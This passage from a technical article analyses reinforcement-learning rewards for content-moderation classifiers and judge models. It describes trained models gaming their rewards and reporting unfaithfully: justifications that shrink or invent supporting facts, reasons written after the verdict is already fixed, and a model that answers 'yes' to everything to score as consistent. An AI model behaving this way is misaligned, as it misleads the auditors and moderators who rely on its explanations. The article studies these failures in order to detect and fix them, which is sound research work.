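Details of the training can shorten the justifications further. Averaging over the tokens of each answer favors short right answers, as it did answer C. Liu and colleagues switched to normalizing over whole sequences to reduce this bias. They describe the change both as part of their general setup and as a response to the collapse, so it isn't clear whether it was in place when the justifications shrank. They also didn't use a KL penalty, though one might have kept the model closer to its original style. The answers of the Arabic meme classifier described earlier shrank similarly.

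A short justification can be good if it keeps the decisive facts. The first sentence and a half of answer A would be enough for most reviewers. But according to Liu and colleagues, the decisive facts were often lost.

The collapse also makes error rates hard to interpret. Liu and colleagues used Gemini-2.5-Pro as a judge, along with a specialized model for detecting hallucinations, and found that the factual error rate fell during training. They attribute most of this improvement to the shrinking text, which leaves fewer claims to get wrong. The rate per justification can fall even if the model becomes less reliable, as in this invented example:

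| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Claims per justification | 15 | 3 |
| Share of claims that are unsupported | 2% | 5% |
| Justifications with at least one unsupported claim | 26% | 14% |

Here each claim has become more than twice as likely to be wrong, but the share of justifications with an error has fallen by almost half. A seller who receives a single notice is better off, because that notice is less likely to contain an error. But the lower share would mislead an auditor who wants to know whether the model has learned to stick to the evidence, since the model now does so less reliably.

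The supervised stage changes the kind of errors the model makes. With reinforcement learning alone, the model increasingly invented or misread instructions, and its reasoning became disorganized, went off topic and broke constraints in the prompt. With a supervised stage first, the reasoning stayed orderly, but the model misstated the policy more often. In the kitten listing example, such an error would be a tidy, step-by-step paragraph that gives the shelters' exception a purpose the rule doesn't mention.

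Liu and colleagues explain the second result by saying that the model writes plausible rationales to support the correct label. But the model isn't given that label during reinforcement learning, so it can only support the verdict it has come to favor. Part of the difference may also have a simpler explanation. A model that keeps writing full paragraphs makes more claims than one whose reasoning has degenerated, so it has more chances to misstate the policy. Counting errors per claim would show how much of the difference this explains.

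The two kinds of error need different checks. A program or a quick look can catch many answers that ignore the instructions. A well-organized justification that misstates the policy is much easier to miss, and a reviewer who doesn't know the policy by heart may well believe it.

### Judge models that stop comparing

A model that chooses the better of two responses has only two possible verdicts, so even with poor reasons it chooses correctly about half the time. Wang and colleagues trained such a judge with a reward for the right choice alone, then measured its rationale consistency, which reflects how many of the human experts' reasons it gave. Rationale consistency fell from 0.2505 to 0.2108 on test cases similar to the training data, and from 0.2385 to 0.1677 on creative writing, a new domain with different annotators.

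These scores are low on a scale from 0 to 1. For every five points the experts made about a case, the model covered about 1.25 before training and 1.05 afterwards. Shorter output is unlikely to explain the decline, because Wang and colleagues require a fixed number of reasons from every model in this evaluation.

The kind of reason changed much more. The share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it to the other rose from 17.76% to 61.97%. Comments on style alone and claims that nobody could check against the two responses also became more common. The untrained model had mostly cited specific evidence, such as the location of an error. The trained model more often wrote that "the code has a logical error" without locating it, or that one response was more detailed.

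Wang and colleagues conclude that the model often picks the winner first and then praises it. The change in wording fits that conclusion, but the flaw counts can't prove it, because a model could compare the responses properly and still write down only the winner's strengths. One-sided praise isn't necessarily a hallucination either, since a reason like "Response B is clearly organized" may be true. But readers can't tell from such a reason why response A lost, and developers can't tell whether the judge checked the facts.

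Lai and colleagues ran a similar experiment with two sizes of Qwen3 and three benchmarks, using the same kind of reward but PPO instead of GRPO. Each cell shows the percentages before and after training. Spurious correctness again means a right verdict with a rejected justification, and the fidelity score counts only cases where both the verdict and the justification pass.

| Model and benchmark | Accuracy | Spurious correctness | Fidelity score |
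|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, HelpSteer3 | 72.9 → 72.9 | 45.8 → 44.6 | 39.5 → 40.4 |
| 8B, RewardBench2 | 82.7 → 89.2 | 24.6 → 25.9 | 62.4 → 66.1 |
| 8B, PPE-Preference | 62.2 → 63.7 | 45.2 → 47.4 | 34.1 → 33.5 |
| 14B, HelpSteer3 | 74.1 → 75.5 | 40.0 → 46.9 | 44.5 → 40.1 |
| 14B, RewardBench2 | 87.9 → 88.1 | 20.1 → 29.0 | 70.2 → 62.5 |
| 14B, PPE-Preference | 65.2 → 65.7 | 36.9 → 45.7 | 41.1 → 35.6 |

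Spurious correctness rose by seven to nine points in the 14B model on all three benchmarks, while accuracy hardly changed. In the 8B model, spurious correctness changed by only one or two points, and not always upwards. Lai and colleagues conclude that rewarding outcomes alone encourages superficial reasoning, but their evidence for this comes mainly from the 14B model.

Before training, the larger of the two models had sounder justifications on every benchmark, but afterwards it had lost most or all of that lead. Perhaps the smaller model had fewer sound justifications to lose, but this is only a guess because each size was trained only once.

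On RewardBench2, the 8B model's accuracy rose by 6.5 points and its fidelity score by 3.7, so more than half of the net gain in right verdicts came with justifications that the judge accepted. A reward for verdicts may improve some of the reasoning when there are many errors to correct. The 14B model started with higher accuracy on this benchmark and its accuracy barely rose, so the reward had little room to improve its reasoning.

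Gemini-3-Pro both wrote the reference rationales and served as the judge, which makes the absolute numbers less certain. For two of the three benchmarks, it also had the right label when it wrote the rationales. But this should affect the same model's results about equally before and after training.

### Reasoning that the verdict doesn't need

None of these measures shows whether the model used its reasoning. The best evidence on that comes from Yu and colleagues, who trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 puzzle tasks with a reward for the answer. Causal importance, which measures how much the answer depends on the written reasoning, fell in 19 of the 40 tasks. Sufficiency, which measures whether a second model can reach an answer from the reasoning alone, fell in 17.

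Neither measure fell in more than half of the tasks. The results therefore show that the reward's effect on reasoning is unreliable, not that it is generally harmful. At the end of training, 18 tasks had a causal importance below 0.1, which means that the model's answer was largely fixed before it started to write.

Outcomes can differ considerably between tasks. On a geometry task, the trained model calculated slopes and line equations to find a point of intersection, and both measures rose. On a matrix task, which requires a series of operations such as mirroring and cropping, accuracy improved but the reasoning shrank to a general plan with no intermediate results. Yu and colleagues suspect that the model learned shortcuts around the individual steps.

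To test whether the reasoning was necessary, they trained the same model again to answer directly. On the tasks where both measures ended below 0.15, the model that answered directly was about five points more accurate on average. On tasks where at least one measure ended high, the reasoning model was 18 points ahead. Zhong and colleagues found a similar pattern. Without reasoning, their 7B model did slightly better on the dataset with shortcuts (96.1% against 94.3%) but ten points worse on OpenToM.

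Both measures of reasoning rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points, and they tended to fall on tasks with smaller gains. Few classifiers have room for a gain that large, since a model that starts at 70% can improve by at most 30 points. The threshold may well be different for classifiers, particularly as Yu and colleagues preferred tasks with many possible answers. But a team that expects reinforcement learning to take its classifier from 85% to 90% can't count on its reasoning improving too.

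### When the assumption holds and what it leaves out

The unfavorable results don't contradict the theorem. Most come from tasks where α and β are probably close together. The theorem's assumption is most plausible when there are many possible answers, no simple rule predicts the label, and the model needs the reasoning to reach its verdict. Competition mathematics meets all three conditions, while moderation often meets none, although a long policy with many exceptions comes closer than a ban on a single product.

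If the verdict doesn't depend on the written reasoning, α and β are equal for any given input, and the reward doesn't affect whether the reasoning is sound. This may be why causal importance tended to stay low on puzzles where it had started low (rank correlation 0.40).

A wrong label reverses the effect. Suppose a reviewer wrongly marks the kitten listing "no violation". Sound reasoning now earns the reward perhaps 5% of the time, and guessing 50%. If half of the rollouts are sound, their average advantage is 1.01 lower than that of the guesses, so training favors the bad arguments. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption can fail, for example when a bias from pre-training happens to produce right answers. They suggest that other methods, such as learning from human feedback, may be necessary in such cases.

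Another limitation is easy to overlook because the theorem puts all unsound reasoning into one category. Suppose the rollouts on the kitten listing divide equally into three kinds:

| Kind of reasoning | Right verdicts | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Applies the rule and the exception | 95% | +0.39 |
| "An animal and a price, so this is a violation" | 93% | +0.34 |
| Guesses | 50% | −0.72 |

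The theorem holds here, since unsound reasoning as a whole has an average advantage of −0.19. But the crude rule gets almost as much reinforcement as the proper argument, and both become more common while guessing declines. Once the guesses are gone, the gap between the crude rule and the proper argument is only 0.08. The crude rule gives the wrong verdict on listings from registered shelters, so how well the model learns the exception depends on how many such listings the training set contains.

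The theorem is also of little help with invented details. If answer A included an extra sentence claiming that the seller has advertised kittens before, the argument would still work without it and the verdict would still be right, so a verdict-only reward would not discourage the invention. The made-up "cash only, more litters coming soon" in answer B even makes "violation" a more natural conclusion, which is correct for this listing. Inventing such details about a clean listing would produce a false alarm and a negative advantage. The reward therefore discourages only inventions that lead to wrong verdicts, and it can encourage those that lead to right ones. This is a particular concern for auditors, who can't find inventions that lead to right verdicts by looking at the classifier's mistakes.

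A team can estimate α and β before training by sampling 16 answers to each of a few hundred inputs, having a judge mark the reasoning as sound or unsound, and comparing the share of right verdicts in the two groups. The comparison has to be made within each input, because easy inputs produce both more sound reasoning and more right verdicts, which would make the difference look much too large if all the answers were pooled. Suppose half the inputs are easy, with 90% sound reasoning and 95% right verdicts, and the other half are hard, with 10% sound reasoning and 50% right verdicts. If the verdict on a given input doesn't depend on the reasoning, the true difference is zero, but pooling would give 91% right verdicts for sound reasoning and 55% for unsound reasoning.

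### Warning signs in the training logs

The reward curve doesn't show any of this. Wang and colleagues trained one judge on verdicts alone and another on both verdicts and reasons. The two received nearly identical rewards for their verdicts throughout training, but the first judge's score for its reasons fell steadily and ended 24.2% below the second's. A team therefore needs to log other quantities as well, preferably on a fixed set of held-out cases.

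| Quantity to log | Warning sign | A more harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Words per justification, separately for each verdict | A steady fall while the reward rises | The model has dropped repetition and kept the decisive facts |
| Unsupported claims, per claim and per justification | The rate per justification falls but the rate per claim doesn't | The model has dropped obvious, well-supported claims |
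| Spurious correctness | A rise while accuracy stays flat | The judge rejects good reasons that the reference lacks |
| Share of reasons that point to nothing specific in the input | A steady rise | Few, if the inputs haven't changed |
| Accuracy when the model has to answer before reasoning | It catches up with normal accuracy | The task has become easy for the model |
| Accuracy on cases from another source or period | A fall while accuracy on familiar cases rises | The policy or the labelling differs between the two sets |

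The first and fifth of these quantities don't need a judge model, so a team can log them at every evaluation. Length is worth plotting separately for each verdict because a model may keep explaining violations while its reasons for "no violation" shrink to a few words. A combined average would then mostly reflect the more common verdict.

The measures that need a judge are noisier. If a test set contains 150 correct verdicts and the judge rejects the justification for 40% of them, the 95% confidence interval is about ±8 points. An increase as large as the one in Lai and colleagues' 14B model would be hard to detect at a single checkpoint. The team can detect it more easily by using the same cases each time and looking for a trend over several checkpoints. If the team saves those checkpoints, it can return to a version from before the increase.

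## Rewarding agreement between the reasoning and the verdict

In answer D of the kitten example, the justification supports "no violation" but the verdict is "violation". A verdict-only reward gives this answer full credit, so several research groups have added a reward for verdicts that follow from the justification. This requires no reference rationales or separate judge model, because the model in training, or a copy of it, can read the justification and answer again.

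GRPO seems to make such contradictions more common. In the study by Huang and colleagues, it lowered the consistency rate from 85.2% to 81.3% on mathematics questions with pictures, and from 82.3% to 79.7% on the video questions of MMVU. Human experts who rated 50 answers from each set also saw a decline, but only by five answers out of 100. *GRPO-CARE* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2025) reports a much lower consistency rate for a model trained with GRPO to watch first-person videos of everyday tasks and pick the next action from a list. GPT-4.1 judged that the reasoning supported the chosen action in only 57.9% of cases. In one answer, the reasoning suggests moving the ball to the golf tee, but the chosen action is to hit it with the club.

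### Answering again with the options shuffled

Huang and colleagues turned their option-shuffling test into a reward, which they call Answer-Consistent Reinforcement Learning (ACRE). For each rollout, the trainer shuffles the answer options, shows the model the question again with the reasoning it already wrote, and asks only for a new answer. The rollout then gets a bonus based on both answers, in addition to the usual reward for a correct first answer. The advantages in this table are for an invented group of five rollouts, one of each kind.

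| First answer | Answer after shuffling | Bonus | Total reward | Advantage with ACRE | Advantage without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 1 | 2 | +1.20 | +1.22 |
| Right | Wrong | 0.9 | 1.9 | +1.08 | +1.22 |
| Wrong | Right | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.15 | −0.82 |
| Wrong | Same wrong answer | 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.89 | −0.82 |
| Wrong | Different wrong answer | 0 | 0 | −1.25 | −0.82 |

The largest change is in the third row, where the reasoning leads to the right option on the second attempt. ACRE almost removes the penalty for this reasoning. This suits video questions, where sound reasoning with a wrong answer was about seven times as common as the reverse in one model that Huang and colleagues examined. But a right answer that becomes wrong after the options are shuffled loses very little reward, so ACRE would do little to discourage answers like D.

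| Measure | After SFT | After GRPO | After ACRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency, mathematics with pictures | 85.2% | 81.3% | 87.5% |
| Consistency, MMVU | 82.3% | 79.7% | 82.8% |
| Same answer after shuffling, MMVU | 31.4% | 49.8% | 74.6% |
| Same answer after shuffling, VideoMME | 12.5% | 25.6% | 29.6% |
| Average accuracy, three video benchmarks | 61.1% | 61.5% | 63.7% |
| Average accuracy, two mathematics benchmarks | 56.8% | 58.3% | 59.8% |

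ACRE more than restored the consistency lost with GRPO, though on MMVU it ended only half a point above the SFT model. On the shuffling test, however, GRPO improved on SFT, so whether GRPO harms consistency depends partly on the test. ACRE did best on the shuffling test, as expected of a model trained on it, but it still changed its answer in 70% of cases on VideoMME.

Most of the gain in video accuracy comes from MMVU, where the score rose from 60.8% to 65.6%. Huang and colleagues also used MMVU to choose the sizes of the bonuses, so this gain is probably somewhat inflated, but even the worst setting they tried reached 62.9%. In one comparison, training took 5.6 GPU hours instead of 4.5. The increase is modest because the second attempt produces only an answer, without new reasoning.

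A moderation classifier would need lettered verdicts, such as "(A) violation, (B) no violation", for the trainer to shuffle. The test is harder to adapt to judges that compare two responses. If the trainer swaps the responses but leaves the reasoning unchanged, its praise for "response B" now applies to the wrong response, and a sound justification fails the test. The trainer would have to swap the names in the reasoning as well.

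### A bonus from a slowly changing copy of the model

Chen and colleagues ask how likely a copy of the model, the reference model, finds the verdict after reading the reasoning. Their method works like this:

1. Keep the rollouts whose accuracy is at least the group average. If verdicts are simply right or wrong, these are the right ones.
2. Give the reference model the question and the reasoning of each remaining rollout, and record the probability p that it assigns to the rollout's verdict. Cap p at 0.95, so that the model gains nothing from going beyond that.
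3. Average the capped probabilities and subtract 0.01. Rollouts at or above this threshold get a bonus of 0.5.

The total reward is

R = accuracy + format + 0.5 · accuracy · [p ≥ threshold]

where the bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Suppose the reference model puts the probability of "violation" at 0.99 after reading the reasoning of A or B, at 0.60 after C and at 0.20 after D. The capped average is 0.675 and the threshold 0.665, so A and B get the bonus and C and D don't. Wrong answers never get it, so the reward can't encourage reasoning that is consistent but wrong, like E.

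The reference model starts as an exact copy of the model in training. Every ten steps, its weights move 0.5% of the way toward the training model's current weights, so after 1,000 steps the starting weights still make up about 61% of the mix. This lets the check improve as the model learns, but makes it hard for the model's bad habits to spread to the reference model.

The reference model also receives the question, which could be a weakness in classification. If it can detect a violation from the listing alone, it will give "violation" a high probability regardless of the reasoning. C, which contains no reasons, would then get the bonus too, so the method does not protect against length collapse on easy cases.

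Chen and colleagues tested their model in familiar kitchens, in new kitchens, and in new settings such as hobbies and work. They also compared several alternatives:

| Training | Familiar kitchens | New kitchens | New settings | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO with KL penalty | 52.3 | 53.2 | 46.7 | 57.9 |
| GRPO without KL penalty | 55.4 | 54.4 | 51.3 | 70.0 |
| Bonus proportional to p | 56.6 | 55.5 | 50.6 | 80.3 |
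| Bonus if the reference model's own answer is right | 55.2 | 54.2 | 49.4 | 86.4 |
| GRPO-CARE | 57.0 | 57.0 | 53.4 | 82.4 |

GRPO-CARE raised consistency by 24.5 points over standard GRPO, but almost half of that gain came from dropping the KL penalty. Dropping it also accounted for 4.6 of the 6.7 points gained in accuracy in new settings. Chen and colleagues suggest that the penalty falls mainly on the reasoning, because it is much longer than the answer, and so stops the reasoning from adapting as the answer changes. Removing the penalty is worth trying before building anything more complicated. The length of the justifications also needs monitoring, since they became much shorter in Meta's moderation models, which had no KL penalty either.

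The bonus itself added 12.4 points of consistency and about two points of accuracy. The difference in accuracy could be noise, since it was measured on 1,321 questions on new settings and has no confidence intervals. The most consistent model in the table was not the most accurate. Chen and colleagues attribute its lower accuracy to randomness in its bonus, which depended on an answer sampled from the reference model.

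They don't report the extra computing time. GRPO with a KL penalty already needs a reference model, so the increase should be small.

### Rewarding certainty when right and doubt when wrong

Mei and colleagues use the model's certainty about the verdict as a stand-in for the quality of its reasoning. Their reasoning is that a good explanation should lead to a clear and correct decision, and a poor one to confusion. Conditional decision entropy (CDE) measures the uncertainty that remains about the verdict d once the model has read the input x and written the explanation e:

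H(d | e, x) = −Σ p(d | e, x) log p(d | e, x)

The sum runs over the possible verdicts. With two verdicts and base-2 logarithms, the entropy is 1 if the model is undecided, 0.5 if it gives one verdict a probability of 89%, and 0.1 at 98.7%. The reward depends on whether the verdict was right:

| Verdict | Confident (entropy 0.1 or less) | Uncertain (entropy 0.5 or more) |
|---|---|---|
| Right | +0.2 | 0 |
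| Wrong | −0.05 | +0.2 |

Between 0.1 and 0.5, the reward rises or falls linearly. A correct verdict also earns the usual 1 point for accuracy, so the model can't gain by being wrong and uncertain. Only confident mistakes get a negative value, which puts them 0.25 points below uncertain mistakes. The published formulas apply the weight of 0.2 twice, which, taken literally, would make all these values a fifth as large.

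The entropy reward can have a large effect even when its weight is small. Suppose all four rollouts on a meme are wrong, three of them confidently. A verdict-only reward gives no signal here. The entropy reward gives the uncertain rollout an advantage of +1.73 and the others −0.58, and a smaller weight wouldn't change these values, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. The model learns to be uncertain about memes it can't yet classify correctly. If all four rollouts are right, it learns to write whatever leaves the least doubt about the verdict. A classifier that is already accurate produces many groups where every rollout is right, and in those groups the entropy reward determines the whole update unless the format scores differ.

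The formula also has a small gap, because entropy measures how certain the model is but not which verdict it favors. If D's reasoning makes the model 99% sure of "no violation" but sampling produces "violation", the correct verdict, D gets the full bonus for a confident right verdict. This would happen in only about one in a hundred such rollouts, and using the probability of the printed verdict instead of entropy, as GRPO-CARE does, would avoid it.

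The full method made the model far more certain than ordinary GRPO did, even when its verdict was wrong. After ordinary GRPO, the average entropy on validation memes was 0.278 for right verdicts and 0.226 for wrong ones, so the model was slightly more certain when it was wrong. The full method reversed the order, with 0.019 for right verdicts and 0.048 for wrong ones. Mei and colleagues emphasize this separation, but an entropy of 0.048 still corresponds to more than 99% certainty. Perhaps the model learned to be certain on training memes, where most of its verdicts were probably right, and that certainty carried over to new ones.

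The entropy reward is one of three parts of their method, ExPO-HM. Before reinforcement learning, a person condenses the annotation guidelines into a short policy manual, with entries such as "Mocking: Belittling or making jokes about a group". In the supervised stage, the prompt includes this manual, and the model learns to name the type of attack or the targeted group, without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning then follows a curriculum. The first half uses only these detailed labels, and the second half mixes them equally with the question of whether the meme is hateful. These are results on Hateful Memes, with each row adding one part:

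| Training | F1, hateful or not | F1, type of attack | Agreement with human reasons (0 to 10) | Average entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on detailed labels, then GRPO | 74.5 | 61.2 | 5.2 | 0.263 |
| Policy manual added | 75.8 | 70.8 | 5.6 | 0.092 |
| Curriculum added | 78.4 | 74.3 | 5.8 | 0.056 |
| Entropy reward added | 81.1 | 75.6 | 6.2 | 0.026 |

Most of the fall in entropy came before the entropy reward was introduced. The manual accounts for most of the improvement on types of attack. The curriculum nearly doubled the length of the answers to the yes-or-no question, from 28 to 52 tokens. Having to name the attack encourages the model to look for it. The entropy reward still added 2.7 points of F1 without noticeably increasing training time (about four hours on eight processors).

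The choice of supervised stage made a larger difference than the entropy reward. When Mei and colleagues kept the curriculum and the entropy reward but started from SFT on "hateful" and "benign" labels, F1 ended at 73.5, about the same as with no supervised stage (73.3). Starting from human-written explanations gave 79.2, and starting from the policy manual gave 81.1. Before reinforcement learning, the model trained on the two labels had scored almost the same as the one trained on the manual.

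Ordinary GRPO left little inconsistency to correct in this case. Human raters found that the verdict followed from the explanation in 96% of the answers after GRPO and in 100% after ExPO-HM. But consistent explanations can still be of little use to a moderator. The raters scored helpfulness at 1.6 after GRPO and 2.2 after ExPO-HM, on a scale from 0 to 4 where 2 means usable only with major edits.

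Mei and colleagues support the use of entropy with a correlation of −0.78 between entropy and the judge's score for the explanations, calculated across 60 results from different models and training methods. This shows that better models tend to have lower entropy. But the reward compares several explanations of the same meme by the same model, and the correlation doesn't show that the one with the lowest entropy is the best.

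### Verdicts on several rules at once

Most platforms have more than one rule, which creates another way for a classifier to contradict itself. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, tested six judge models on 500 exchanges between a user and an AI system, using 57 rules adapted from OpenAI's specification for its models. They asked each judge whether a response broke any of the rules, and in separate calls whether it broke each single rule. If breaking one rule means breaking the set, the verdicts should satisfy

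verdict on the set = max(verdict on rule 1, verdict on rule 2, …)

with "yes" counting as 1, "unsure" as ½ and "no" as 0.

Suppose the marketplace adds a second rule, that sellers may not publish their home address. Asked about each rule separately, a model says the kitten listing breaks the ban on live animals but not the address rule. Asked about both rules together, it should then say that the listing breaks at least one. If it says the listing breaks neither, it is inconsistent in this sense, even if its reasoning goes through both rules and finds no problem with either.

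The judges were inconsistent in this way in roughly 10% to 30% of cases with two rules and in 40% to 80% with all 57, almost always because they were more lenient when they saw all the rules at once. In one case, an AI system told a parent that melatonin is generally safe for a ten-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that this response broke the rule against regulated advice when it saw that rule alone, but found no major violations when it saw all the rules. Checking each of a judge's answers on its own would miss the problem, because the verdict on the full set nearly always matched the rule-by-rule verdicts in the same answer.

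Liao and colleagues first tried SFT, which required examples in which the verdict on the set agrees with the separate verdicts. These were hard to produce because the models were rarely consistent, and models trained on them generalized poorly to new cases.

With GRPO, the model doesn't need examples to imitate, only a score for its own verdicts. Before training, a frozen copy of the model judges every rule separately, twice per case. The reward for a verdict on the whole set is the probability that it matches the combined separate verdicts:

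reward for "yes" = 1 − Πᵢ P(rule i is not "yes")

reward for "no" = Πᵢ P(rule i is "no")

reward for "unsure" = Πᵢ P(rule i is not "yes") − Πᵢ P(rule i is "no")

Suppose the frozen model answers "yes" and "no" on live animals, and "no" and "unsure" on the home address. The chance that neither rule gets a "yes" is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and the chance that both get a "no" is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The reward is therefore 0.5 for an overall verdict of "yes", 0.25 for "no" and 0.25 for "unsure". The model being trained earns another 0.1 for listing a verdict on every rule and 0.3 if its overall verdict follows from that list.

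The model could also become consistent in an unwanted way, by changing its verdicts on single rules. The usual KL penalty doesn't address this well, because it discourages changes on the prompts with the full set of rules, where Liao and colleagues want the model to change. They switched it off and added a separate penalty for drift on single-rule prompts:

penalty = average over tokens of KL(frozen model ‖ trained model)

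At each step, the trainer replays some of the frozen model's single-rule answers and penalizes the trained model for giving their tokens different probabilities.

In Gemma-4-31B, inconsistency fell from 71% to 38% on new cases. The trained model changed 36% of its verdicts on the full set of rules but only 3.7% of those on single rules, so the penalty seems to have worked. Its reasoning also grew from 1,600 to 2,200 tokens on average. Qwen3-8B became more consistent too, but by answering "yes" to almost everything. With 57 rules, at least one separate verdict is probably "yes" in most cases, so a model can get most of the reward without reading the response.

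The separate verdicts may be wrong. If a model checks 57 rules separately and wrongly flags each one 1% of the time, and these errors are independent, it will report at least one violation in 44% of clean cases. Training for consistency would carry these false alarms over to the verdict on the full set. Liao and colleagues had no correct labels for their cases, so their results don't show whether the judges became more accurate. A marketplace has labels, and should check precision as well as consistency.

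The formula can also require the wrong verdict when an exception is written as a separate rule. If the marketplace did this with the shelters' exception, a shelter's listing would break the ban on live animals when judged against that ban alone, but comply with the rules as a whole. Liao and colleagues include any rules that a rule refers to in its separate call, which solves this if the cross-references are complete.

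The method takes a lot of compute. Two verdicts on each of 57 rules for 4,115 training cases require about 470,000 calls, and training Gemma then took 31 hours on four H200 processors. Requiring the judge to list a verdict for every rule takes much less compute, but compared with a plain prompt it helped only three of the six models and made two worse. Rewriting the rules may be a better first step. Two automatically revised versions that state which rules take precedence made about a fifth of the cases consistent and only 4% inconsistent, without any training.

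### When standardizing cancels the bonus

A classifier should also reach the same verdict if a seller words the same listing differently. Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, measured how often models do this on simple ordering puzzles. One version of a puzzle might contain "Amy is in front of Bob" and the other "Bob is behind Amy", with the same answer to the yes-or-no question. On 33% of the puzzles, GPT-5-mini was right on only one of the two versions, even though its overall accuracy was similar on both (70% and 72%).

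It seems natural to add a bonus for agreement. Suppose the model answers a second version of the kitten listing five times, and four of the answers are "violation". The bonus is 0.5 times the share of these answers that match the rollout's verdict. In a group of four rollouts on the original listing, three right and one wrong, the rewards are:

| Verdict | Accuracy | Bonus | Total | Advantage with bonus | Advantage without |
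|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violation (three rollouts) | 1 | 0.4 | 1.4 | +0.58 | +0.58 |
| No violation (one rollout) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −1.73 | −1.73 |

With only two possible verdicts, the bonus has no effect unless it is large enough to reverse the training signal. Every rollout with the same verdict gets the same bonus, so the group contains only two different rewards, and standardizing gives the same advantages for 1.4 and 0.1 as for 1 and 0 or +1 and −1. The signal reverses when a popular wrong verdict gets a higher reward than an unpopular right one. The reward curve would not show this, because the total reward still rises as the model becomes more consistent.

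The bonuses in ACRE, GRPO-CARE and ExPO-HM avoid this because they depend on the reasoning in each rollout. Two rollouts with the same verdict can get different bonuses, and standardization does not remove the difference.

Another solution is to pool the rollouts from both versions before standardizing. This matters most when the wording decides the verdict. If all four rollouts are right on one version and all four are wrong on the other, separate groups give no signal, whereas a pooled group gives +1 to the right ones and −1 to the wrong ones. Pooling also lets the bonus take effect, as in this example with four rollouts on each version:

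| Rollouts | Separate groups | Pooled, no bonus | Pooled, with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1, right (three) | +0.58 | +1 | +0.86 |
| Version 1, wrong (one) | −1.73 | −1 | −0.61 |
| Version 2, right (one) | +1.73 | +1 | +1.34 |
| Version 2, wrong (three) | −0.58 | −1 | −1.10 |

The wrong answer on version 1 is now penalized less than those on version 2, because it agrees with three other mistakes. Giving the bonus only for correct verdicts is safer. Pooling creates a separate problem, since every rollout on an easy version may get a positive advantage, however poor its reasoning.

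Liao and colleagues changed a different part of the calculation, dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead of that of each group. A reward gap of 1.3 between right and wrong verdicts then produces a stronger update than a gap of 1, so a bonus for agreement would at least give more weight to the listings on which the versions agree.

In Jiang and Zhai's experiments, GRPO improved results on puzzles unlike those in training, but many failures remained. SFT carried over very little.

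### Consistent and invented

None of these rewards compares the justification with the listing. The next table shows the advantages of the six kitten answers, assuming that the probability of "violation" after the reasoning is 0.99 for A and B, 0.60 for C, 0.20 for D, 0.01 for E and 0.40 for F.

| Answer | Verdict only | GRPO-CARE bonus | Entropy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, sound | +0.71 | +1.07 | +0.89 |
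| B, invented quotation | +0.71 | +1.07 | +0.89 |
| C, no reasons | +0.71 | +0.27 | +0.49 |
| D, contradicts itself | +0.71 | +0.27 | +0.49 |
| E, consistent but wrong | −1.41 | −1.34 | −1.63 |
| F, no reasons and wrong | −1.41 | −1.34 | −1.13 |

Both rewards discourage D, as intended, but they also reinforce B more strongly than a verdict-only reward does, because B's verdict follows from its made-up quotation.

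When a listing is less obvious, an invented justification can earn more reward than an honest one. Suppose a seller writes only "Kittens available, message me for details", and the correct label is "violation". An honest justification, that the listing gives no price, leaves the probability of "violation" at 0.70. A second justification, with the invented detail that the seller wants "£40, cash only", raises it to 0.99. If these are the only two correct answers in the group, GRPO-CARE's threshold is 0.815 and only the invented justification gets the bonus. The entropy reward also favors it, by the full 0.2 points. A team that rewards consistency therefore needs to check the justification separately against the listing and the rules.

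## Rewarding justifications that match the evidence

A reward can catch the made-up quotation in answer B of the kitten example only if it compares the justification with something outside the answer. Researchers have used experts' comments, reference justifications from a stronger model, labelled facts about the input, and an encyclopedia. This choice largely determines which inventions the reward can catch and how much it costs.

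### Against the points that experts made

Wang and colleagues turned their measure of rationale consistency into a reward for models that choose the better of two responses. A judge model matches the reasons to the experts' points as before, but their order now counts too. The model lists its most important reasons first, and average precision scores the list:

reason score = (1/H) Σₖ P@k · hitₖ

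H is the number of expert points, hitₖ is 1 if the reason at rank k matches a point and 0 if not, and P@k is the share of the first k reasons that match. The reward is this score if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong.

With the same three expert points on the kitten listing as before (live animals, a price, no registered shelter), four lists of reasons would score as follows:

| Reasons, in order | Ranks that match | Calculation | Score |
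|---|---|---|---|
| Live kittens; £40; private account | 1, 2, 3 | (1/1 + 2/2 + 3/3) / 3 | 1.00 |
| More litters coming soon; live kittens; £40; private account | 2, 3, 4 | (1/2 + 2/3 + 3/4) / 3 | 0.64 |
| "A private seller is selling live animals" | 1 | (1/1) / 3 | 0.33 |
| Live kittens; five wrong guesses; £40 | 1, 7 | (1/1 + 2/7) / 3 | 0.43 |

The invented reason in the second row lowers the score because it comes first. It would not lower the score at the end of the list. Read literally, the formula also counts any reason in the best matching as a full hit, even if the judge gives the match a partial score such as 0.25. A team that copies this reward should set a minimum score for a hit.

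For the main test, Wang and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models of different sizes with this reward and two more with a reward for the verdict alone, keeping everything else the same. RM-Bench and JudgeBench are collections of response pairs in which one response is known to be better.

| Model and reward | RM-Bench | RM-Bench, safety part | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, verdict only | 83.6 | 91.7 | 70.0 |
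| 14B, verdict and reasons | 86.7 | 93.2 | 79.1 |
| 30B, verdict only | 84.9 | 93.6 | 75.7 |
| 30B, verdict and reasons | 87.1 | 93.6 | 82.0 |

JudgeBench has 350 pairs, so the gains amount to 32 more correct verdicts for the 14B model and 22 more for the 30B model. The larger gain is well beyond what chance in the choice of test pairs would explain, while the smaller one is borderline. On the safety part of RM-Bench, which is the closest to content moderation, the reward for reasons added 1.5 points to one model and nothing to the other. Both models were already above 91% there, so they had less room to improve.

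The better verdicts have two plausible explanations. A reward for reasons gives a training signal even when all verdicts in a group are right, as long as some reasons are better than others. The model trained on reasons also learned from the experts' comments, which the other model never received. The comparison therefore shows that the comments are useful for training, but not that a reward is the best way to use them, since fine-tuning on the same comments might also have helped.

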